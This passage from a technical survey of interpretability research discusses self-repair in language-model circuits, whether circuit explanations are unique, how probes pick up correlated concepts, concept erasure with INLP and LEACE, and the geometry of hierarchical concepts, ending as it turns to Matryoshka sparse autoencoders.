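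A counterweight doesn't have to oppose the answer in the intact network. The IOI backups, which go from 0.57 to 1.68, also contribute more as the signal weakens. The gradual response that Gong and colleagues measured fits this account, even though they describe backups as dormant. If the response is linear, an "else" doesn't take effect at any particular point. The description of a backup still has to mention the name movers, because the backup's contribution depends on theirs at every signal strength.

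### How much repair remains in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of compensation on the IOI task. When they ablated heads that retrieve the answer, they split the result into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the direct contribution that Gupta and colleagues removed, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the contribution regained when heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N comes from the final rescaling of the activation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other components. Some of the 0.51 could also come from counterweights, since B includes every component that they did not classify as a suppressor.

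They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows three of them, with all figures in logits. "Frozen" means the researchers held the selected heads at their normal outputs so the heads couldn't respond.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
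| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired all the damage and ended up slightly more confident in the right name, while the largest repaired only about a third of it. One reason is that the largest model's suppressing heads normally subtract only about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest, so there is less suppression to remove.

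Freezing the backups in the largest model increased the loss by 0.30, so they were still present. But they were spread across more heads: covering 90% of the positive response took one head in the model with 1 billion parameters and 34 in the one with 12 billion. Ablating a part may therefore measure its importance more accurately in a larger model, though a complete list of its backups becomes longer. These models are small by current standards, and the trend could differ for other tasks.

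### Parts that override others

A part can also prevent another from acting while both are intact. The suppressing heads do this to some extent. Wang and colleagues had already found "negative name movers", which attend to the correct name and lower its score. They speculated that these heads make the model less confident, so that its mistakes produce a smaller loss during training.

Attribution graphs show such relations between individual features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built them for an 18-layer language model by replacing its MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, each connection is the direct effect of one active feature on another, or on the output, for one prompt, and a negative connection is inhibitory.

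Inhibition is easiest to see when it is incomplete. Suppose a feature receives 3 from one source and −2 from another. Its activity is 1, and the graph includes both connections. If the second source supplied −4 instead, the total would be below zero and the feature would be inactive. The graph covers only active features, so it would omit both this feature and the connection that suppressed it. To find them, researchers could compare the prompt with one that doesn't activate the inhibiting feature, or switch that feature off and see which features become active.

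A chain of connections can also mislead when one part cancels another's effect. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In a network, a feature might similarly both weaken an answer and activate a part that offsets the weakening. Each connection would be real, but removing the feature would leave the answer unchanged. Mueller therefore advises reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two parts it joins.

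### Grouping features into supernodes

Researchers simplify attribution graphs by grouping related features into supernodes. An ungrouped graph is hard to read because dictionaries often split one concept among several narrow features. Grouping also helps with ablation, because removing one feature may have no effect if others supply the same information, as in an OR gate. Researchers can remove the whole group to test whether the network needs that information.

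People usually do the grouping by hand, which is slow. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) automates it by giving the features' descriptions to a language model. The test used two-step questions about capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The method found a supernode for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 prompts, and its supernodes were as interpretable as those made by people.

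Grouping latents by description works only if the descriptions are complete. If the latent for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" direction, a "starts with S" supernode would probably leave that latent out. A supernode can also hide the fact that some of its members are mutually exclusive, such as "blue square" and "blue circle" in a "blue" group.

### Absence rules

Some overriding happens in attention, where these graphs can leave it out. Friedman and colleagues point out that feature-circuit methods, including the original attribution graphs, take as given how much attention each token receives, so the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why one token received more attention than another. Concurrent work has begun to add that explanation.

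The absence rules introduced in the first section depend on interactions between parts. Friedman and colleagues describe most of their latents as lists of token pairs, any of which can activate the latent, much like an OR gate. For example, one latent in GPT-2 small is active on the "com" at the end of a web address when "://" came earlier, but "twitter" suppresses it if it also appears.

The cause is competition for attention. The amounts of attention that a token pays to itself and to earlier tokens add up to 1, so one token's gain is another's loss. Let v₁ be how strongly "://" promotes the latent and s₁ the attention score it gets from "com", and let v₂ and s₂ be the same for "twitter". If these were the only two tokens receiving attention, the input to the latent would be

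$$\frac{e^{s_1}v_1 + e^{s_2}v_2}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

Friedman and colleagues found that "twitter" had the higher attention score (s₂ > s₁) and an effect on the latent (v₂) just below zero, so the result is less than half of v₁. This means "twitter" suppresses the latent mainly by drawing attention away from "://", and hardly at all through its direct effect.

Most latents across all layers have an absence rule, and these rules are more common in later layers than in the first. This count is based on the model's weights and includes any latent with a distracting feature, meaning another input feature that gets more attention than the latent's strongest one and has a negative effect. Because there are 24,576 input features, some of these pairs may rarely occur together in real text. Friedman and colleagues found that 5% to 25% of the examples containing a latent's main token pair also contained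 the distracting feature, and that the latent was less active on those examples. For first-layer latents, they also inserted the distracting word into existing texts, and each added copy reduced the latent's activity further.

That gradual fall means an absence rule isn't always a strict exception. A latent's activation may instead depend on how many tokens promote it and how many suppress it. Friedman and colleagues call these counting rules and found a few examples, including a latent that is more active when the word "games" appears several times.

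The exception for "twitter" looks more like the exception for "short" than the one for Montreal, because a Twitter address is still a web address. Friedman and colleagues compare it to the exceptions that Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs. The competition for attention takes place in GPT-2, but the SAE determines which direction counts as the "end of a web address" latent. Another latent may represent Twitter addresses. If so, the exception would come at least partly from how the SAE divided the cases.

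## Is there only one circuit for a given behaviour?

Researchers can find several circuits for the same behaviour that each pass the usual tests. Each circuit can be enough to produce the behaviour, but the claim that one of them is how the network produces it normally rules out the others. These alternatives can come from OR gates and backup parts, among other sources.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

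Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the standards for validity. To test whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, the researchers trained networks small enough for them to list the candidates. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

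There are many ways to compute XOR. One is "a or b, unless both", a broad rule with an exception. Another is "a without b, or b without a", two mutually exclusive cases. To explain a network fully, researchers have to identify which algorithm it uses and which neurons carry out each step. They can look for the circuit first and then interpret it, or choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network.

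| Search | Standard | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first: find a circuit | It computes XOR perfectly when run alone | 85 circuits |
| Circuit first: interpret it | Each neuron's activity matches a logic gate, given what its inputs mean | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Algorithm first: locate it | Changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons always have the same effect on the output | 159 locations, including some for each of the two algorithms tested |

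The circuit-first search alone gave 45,543 explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one.

Language models are much larger, but they also perform more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then levelled off. A network with less spare capacity may therefore have fewer possible explanations. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

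### Searching for a circuit unlike the first

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on the IOI task from the last section, where the model has to choose the correct name from two. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They tested each circuit with every connection outside it set to zero.

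Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Eight other tests, most of them on grammar, gave similar pairs, which shared 5% to 11% of their connections.

Twenty searches on the IOI task produced circuits that used 7,382 different connections in total, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the circuits have no common core. But each circuit kept only about 3% of GPT-2's connections, so we would expect none to appear in all 20 by chance. The 11 shared connections scored over 90% by themselves, and three of them scored 87%. When the researchers banned those three, they could no longer find a circuit with accuracy above 80%.

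When they divided the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, the search found a good circuit for each group that used none of the three core connections. So whether a core exists depends on what counts as one behaviour.

They also prove, under some assumptions, that circuits with little in common must exist. If the output is roughly a sum of contributions from thousands of connections, an enormous number of subsets of those connections will have nearly the same sum. The model's answer changes only when the sum crosses a threshold, so these subsets all give the same answer. But such subsets would exist even if the network had a single, widely distributed mechanism, so finding several circuits doesn't show that it has several mechanisms.

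Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup parts because all of them are active in the intact network. However, removing either of the two circuits reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though over 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Each circuit works when everything else is off, but neither can replace the other in the full model.

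### Alternatives within one group of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three language models, using questions that needed two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to work out that the character is Simba and then answer "Scar".

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity at the last token with their activity when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so all of them can be tested. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

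| Model | All 12 neurons change the answer | Two separate subsets each change it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 questions | 3 of those 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of those 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of those 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence as a margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate answer. Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

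Simple arithmetic would produce such a pattern. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 2. If the margin is 3, any two neurons are enough to change the answer, so the first pair and the second pair are alternatives. If the margin is 5, changing the answer takes three neurons, and any two groups of three share at least two members. The neurons are the same in both cases, and none is a backup for another. In Yavuz's data, the neurons' effects were close to additive, so some of the alternatives probably exist only because the answer changes at a threshold.

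Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that alternative circuits may have little to do with the particular question the model is answering. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, and for eight of the ten questions, separate subsets of these neurons each caused at least half of the drop. But replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital-city questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

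### Different connections, same computation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. Similarly, SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these different circuits also compute different things. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C".

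The researchers kept the task fixed and changed how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, with three samples of each, for 75 circuits in total. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their connections on average. But circuits from two samples of the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

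To see whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions, then added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. The "band-specific" connections were therefore useful for all bands. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

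The researchers also checked that this transfer test could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models that used separate components for the two rules, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the copying circuits carry out the same computation, although the transfer between them wasn't perfect. In the largest model, circuits found with rare tokens scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found with common tokens scored only 72% on rare ones. They attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare tokens have more connections.

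In another test, they took a model's activation at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from a different band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test used late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could pass the test if they represent the answer in the same format.

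### Different choices, different descriptions

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Mahale examines whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For that use, two competent analysts examining the same system should give compatible descriptions of it.

Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of the 15,840 combinations for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how many components it had.

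Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in many components of the early layers, and the second most common placed it in a few components of the late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements still differed 27% of the time. Statements based on random circuits differed 38% of the time, so the searches found something, but not enough for analysts to agree reliably.

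### What the two studies measured

Both studies compared which prompts the circuits answered correctly, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. If each circuit is right on 95% of prompts, p_e is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so two such circuits could agree on 90% of prompts and have a kappa of about zero. Kappa therefore shows whether circuits fail on the same prompts, but circuits with a high kappa may still succeed in different ways.

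| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 160 million parameters and up | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Token frequency and sample | Seven analysis choices |
| Circuit accuracy | 80–97% | 51–95%, higher for large circuits |
| Agreement on prompts | 78–93% | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15–0.27 between bands | 0.015 |
| Conclusion | Same computation | Not interchangeable |

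The kappas are low in both studies. Makou and colleagues attribute this to errors that vary from one search to the next, while Mahale takes it as evidence that the circuits are functionally different.

A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. A circuit that can't do the task isn't a rival explanation of how the model does it. But the small circuits' poor accuracy doesn't fully explain the low kappa, which was below 0.05 at every size, including the largest. The largest circuits make few errors, and those errors may fall on prompts where the two names are nearly tied and any small difference can change the answer.

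The choice of prompts could also matter, because the random seed selected them in Mahale's design. If two circuits were scored on different prompts, their kappa would be near zero even if the circuits were identical, so the figure is meaningful only if all circuits were scored on the same prompts.

The transfer test has the opposite weakness, because it compares average accuracy and two different methods can be equally accurate. The transformers with two rules show that the test can distinguish copying from using a memorised table, but it might not distinguish two ways of copying.

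### What would decide between them

A better comparison would include only circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well, and would test them all with the same prompts and the same type of ablation. It would compare the circuits on the difference between the two names' logits for each prompt, since right-or-wrong scores don't show near ties. If the circuits perform the same computation, these differences should correlate across prompts, including unusual prompts not used in the search. Researchers could also insert one circuit's activations into another at a middle layer, before the answer is available.

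Even if two circuits always gave the same outputs, the network might have one route or several. Makou and colleagues note that only removing several circuits in a targeted way could show that a model has independent routes. If it has two, removing either circuit alone should leave the behaviour intact, but removing both should destroy it. In their copying experiments, removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero. This and the similar result for GPT-2 suggest that the circuits are different selections from one computation, not independent ways of doing the task.

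### Explanations at different levels

Having several valid explanations may not be a problem if they describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations can coexist in this way. For example, an explanation in terms of attention heads doesn't conflict with one in terms of neurons if grouping the neurons gives the heads and both explanations predict the same results when a researcher intervenes on the network.

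This defence works fairly well for the copying circuits. The connections common to all bands involve many heads that attend to the previous token, and heads that find an earlier match and copy what came next. "Find the earlier match and copy the next token" could therefore correctly describe circuits whose individual connections differ.

Different levels of detail can't reconcile the explanations of the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level. The descriptions "a or b, unless both" and "a without b, or b without a" give the same outputs but require different intermediate steps. Different levels of detail also can't reconcile "mainly early layers" with "mainly late layers", since both describe where the most important components are.

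Describing circuits in less detail can also increase agreement by making the explanation less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with circuits made of individual neurons, across six tasks and five models. With one search method, typically 89% of the components in one prompt's circuit also appeared in most of the other circuits for the same task, compared with 4% of neurons. But removing another task's component circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, so the agreement came largely from components that the model needs for everything. The paper also reports that, even at the component level, circuits found by two search methods for the same task had only 23% of components in common.

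A more practical defence is that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that, on this view, it doesn't matter if there are several explanations, as long as they help people predict or control what the network does. Whether one circuit is enough then depends on the task. To change "Scar" to "Simba", someone needs only one subset of neurons that does it, but to prevent that change they have to know about every such subset, because if they protected only one, the others could still cause it.

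## Do probes for different concepts read separate information?

Earlier sections used probes as an independent check on latents. Each probe's training loss depends only on how well it predicts one concept. There is no shared penalty on total activity and no limit of k active probes, so training doesn't push a "starts with S" probe to stay inactive when a "short" probe is active. Both can respond to the word "short". Labels exclude each other only if a single classifier has to choose one of them.

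Probes for different concepts may rely partly on the same information. A probe learns whatever helps predict its label, including information about other concepts that tend to occur with the labeled one.

### How a correlated concept leaks into a probe

Suppose a network represents concepts A and B along perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1. Half of the inputs have A. B is present in 80% of the inputs with A and in 20% of those without. The simplest probe is the difference of means, which is the average activation with A minus the average without it:

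$$(a + 0.8\,b) - 0.2\,b = a + 0.6\,b$$

This direction has a cosine of 0.6/√1.36, or about 0.51, with b, although the network keeps the two concepts at right angles.

The probe can still classify correctly. Its score is 0 when neither concept is present, 0.6 for B alone, 1 for A alone and 1.6 for both. A threshold of 0.8, halfway between the average scores with and without A, separates the two groups. But the scores for A alone and B alone are only 0.2 from the threshold, so noise causes errors mainly when just one of the concepts is present. Steering a model with this direction also adds some of B.

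The same thing happens with a parent and child. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, 20% of inputs have the parent alone and 5% have both, so the difference of means is s + 0.2h for "starts with S" and h + 0.79s for "short". The child's probe therefore resembles the absorbing latent, whose direction was h + s. But the parent's probe scores 1.2 on "short" and 1 on "snake", so it still detects the child. Leakage makes a probe less specific, but it doesn't cause the missed cases that absorption causes in a latent.

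Linear regression can remove most of the leak because it takes into account how B varies among inputs with the same label. If the activations also contain random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, regression gives

$$a + \frac{0.6\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 0.16}\,b$$

where 0.16 is the variance of B within each group. The share of b is 0.035 when σ is 0.1 and 0.3 when σ is 0.4, and it approaches 0.6 as the noise grows. In noisy data, B is useful evidence about A, so the best predictor uses it. A penalty on large weights, which many probes include, has the same effect as extra noise.

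*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes what happens to logistic regression when a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes. In the example without noise, that direction is exactly a, however often B accompanies A, as long as some inputs have one without the other. If A and B always occur together, a + b predicts A as well as a does, and no training method can distinguish the two directions without different inputs.

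### Erasing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) found that a new linear probe can often still read a concept after the first probe's direction is removed. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, removes the component of every activation along the probe's direction, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats these steps until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

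Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates modern language models, using words with a male or female bias. A linear probe initially told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Ten rounds reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "he" minus "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions encode gender.

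Ravfogel and colleagues chose the biased words by their position along the single direction from "she" to "he", so the other directions must correlate with it, which is also how they describe those directions. This result therefore doesn't show that the network stores many copies of one concept. Exact copies would disappear in the first round. If a network always wrote A equally along two directions, the best probe would use their sum, and removing the sum would remove both copies.

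The earlier example shows where the later directions can come from. Without noise, the first probe finds a. After a is removed, B still predicts A with 80% accuracy, so the second probe finds b. Removing b then erases the information about B as well.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the difference of means hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that a linear probe can't improve on a constant guess, by any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. It then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For a concept that is either present or absent, the edit is

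$$r(x) = x - c\,\big(w \cdot (x - \mu)\big)$$

Here μ is the average activation, c is the difference of means, and w is the regression direction, scaled so that w·c = 1. The method, also called LEACE, uses regression to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. In the example, w is a and c is a + 0.6b, so the component left along b is B − 0.6A, apart from a constant.

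| Method | What remains along b | Linear probe for A | Linear probe for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | B | 80% correct | 100% correct |
| INLP, two rounds | nothing | guessing | guessing |
| LEACE | B − 0.6A | learns nothing | 100% correct |

LEACE hides A from ordinary linear probes without destroying B, but a nonlinear probe could still recover A completely because the four combinations of A and B leave four different values. Even a linear probe could do so if it were trained only on inputs with B, where the remaining value is 0.4 with A and 1 without. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warn that gender may be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each group. It also notes that a linear score can still rank inputs usefully when the group averages are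 equal.

### Information that is readable but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information a probe can read from it. BERT is an early Google language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides. They erased a property with INLP and checked whether BERT got worse at this task. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

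| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

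The probe identified where phrases began far more accurately than guessing, which would score 59%, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more harm than the random control. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence because INLP removed almost all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on a property.

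"Unused" applies only to the layer and task tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, erasing phrase-end information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while the random control lowered it to 57.3%, so the information may have mattered slightly.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasing the tags did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

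Another test erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't correct for correlations between features. Random erasure had no effect. *LEACE* attributes the gap between the two methods to the older one's damage to other information.

LEACE probably also damages information other than the concept it erases. In the worked example, it changes the value along b from 1 to 0.4 when both concepts are present, so later layers that use B receive a distorted signal. In Pythia 12B, erasing part of speech raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, above the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech alone seems unlikely to raise the loss that much.

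### Does a child add something perpendicular to its parent?

The worked example assumed the network's concepts are at right angles. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect something similar for parent and child concepts. They study the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's output vector.

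They require that a direction for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different animals. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the "animal" direction. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", steering towards animals would also favour dogs over cats. With each concept vector scaled to match these dot products, they prove that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

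The "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. The "mammal" vector overlaps with the "animal" vector because it includes it, while the distinguishing part is perpendicular to the "animal" vector and so has no overlap with it.

A model could then represent a mammal by adding the two parts, and a researcher could read or change one without affecting the other. But Chanin and colleagues proved that a sparsity penalty favours absorption in this same arrangement, with s as the parent and h as the perpendicular part. Finding absorption in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the network itself mixes the two concepts.

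Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosine between a parent category's direction and the part of the child's direction that distinguishes it from the parent was close to zero. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. The mammal–reptile change had a standard deviation of 1.2, though, so individual pairs of words did shift.

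*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear almost everywhere. Park and colleagues whiten the word vectors before measuring angles, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. Whitening pushes the vectors towards right angles, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

Suppose whitening makes the vectors for three words, u, v and w, exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. We can invent a category whose vector is their average, (u + v + w)/3. This average has a dot product of 1/3 with both u and itself, so it is perpendicular to u minus the average. The theorem's prediction therefore holds even for a meaningless category. The critics found similar patterns for nonsense categories, untrained word vectors, and "joy" and "sadness", which one might expect to point in opposite directions.

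The published version of the original paper includes controls that address part of this objection. When Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, the right angles remained, because a parent's list of words contains the child's. They then estimated each concept from a separately drawn random 70% of its words. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. Real parents also fitted the prediction much better than randomly chosen ones. So the pattern in WordNet isn't only a product of high dimensions, although right angles alone are weak evidence that a model uses a hierarchy.

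The pattern may come from the text rather than from any special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. They model this association as falling exponentially with distance in the hierarchy and build word vectors from it alone. These vectors reproduce the nearly right angles, though imperfectly, even without noise. For a small tree of organisms, the model also predicts that the main directions first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma 2B's vectors broadly follow this order.

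The origin of the right angles matters for claims about how the network computes, but not for reading parent and child separately. The final layer alone is limited evidence for such claims. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined the earlier layers. They learned a separate linear map for each level of a hierarchy, such as from a city to its country and from a country to its region.

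In Llama 3.1 8B, these maps identified the right parent 52% to 93% of the time, depending on the subject area. To test whether the model uses the directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the "part of France" direction from the activation for "Paris" and added the "part of Germany" direction. Such edits made the new parent more likely than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases.

Because each level has its own map, the answers can conflict. The maps placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India but correctly gave its region as Eastern Asia. They also identified a dolphin as a cetacean but classified cetaceans as fish. The method provides no way to tell which of the conflicting answers is right.

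### Can a concept have more than one direction?

The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the one the network uses to write it. Suppose the network writes concepts A and B along directions a and b, which have a cosine of 0.9. To detect A without interference from B, a probe has to be perpendicular to b, so it points along a − 0.9b, which has a cosine of only 0.44 with a. Subtracting 0.9b resembles the "and is not *short*" exception in an SAE encoder, but here it cancels the interference from B, so the probe still responds when both concepts are present.

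*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's writing and reading directions can be almost perpendicular. Different features can also have nearly the same writing direction or nearly the same reading direction. These cases disappear if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. In the example, a probe that gives A a score of 1 needs a length of about 2.3, which also amplifies noise. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns a writing direction and a reading direction for each concept in a vision network.

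A concept may also lack a direction that works in every context. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a linear probe can separate the values of a concept even if no consistent direction changes one value into another. For instance, a probe could recognise three objects in any picture even if going from two apples to three changes the activation differently from going from two cars to three.

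Separate probes do not necessarily correspond to separate components. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) studies 192 probe directions for the squares of a game board and their colours. It approximately recovers them from a smaller set of shared parts, which combine information about the square with information about the colour. The paper does not claim that the network uses this structure.

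Related concepts can nevertheless have distinct and repeatable directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derives vectors for 1,036 concepts from sets of stories, then repeats the process with each half of the stories. In all three models tested, the distance from each concept's vector to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times what the estimated noise would explain. But a repeatable direction can still include part of another concept's direction. If B accompanies A equally often in both halves of the stories, both halves will give the same mixed vector for A, such as a + 0.6b.

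### Probes and latents as detectors

On the first-letter task, no SAE latent matched the probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) makes a broader comparison between ordinary probes and probes that take an SAE's latents as input. It includes difficult conditions where one might expect ready-made concepts to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. The probes on latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement.

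Comparing accuracy favours the probe, because researchers train and test it on the same labels. An SAE learns without labels, so a latent can score low because it detects the concept poorly or because, like some first-letter latents, it represents something slightly different from the label.

Combining latents can also hide absorption. A probe that adds the activities of the "starts with S" and "short" latents detects the letter in both "snake" and "short", though neither latent alone detects it in both. To work for every word, the probe must include a term for each latent that has absorbed the letter, and finding those latents requires labelled examples.

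## Can a dictionary be trained so that broad and narrow features fire together?

Standard training favours absorption, in which a broad latent fails to fire on some inputs where a narrower one does. To keep both active, researchers can change the loss to penalise absorption, or change the encoder so that it cannot learn these exceptions.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries. The smallest consisted of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and the largest of all 65,536.

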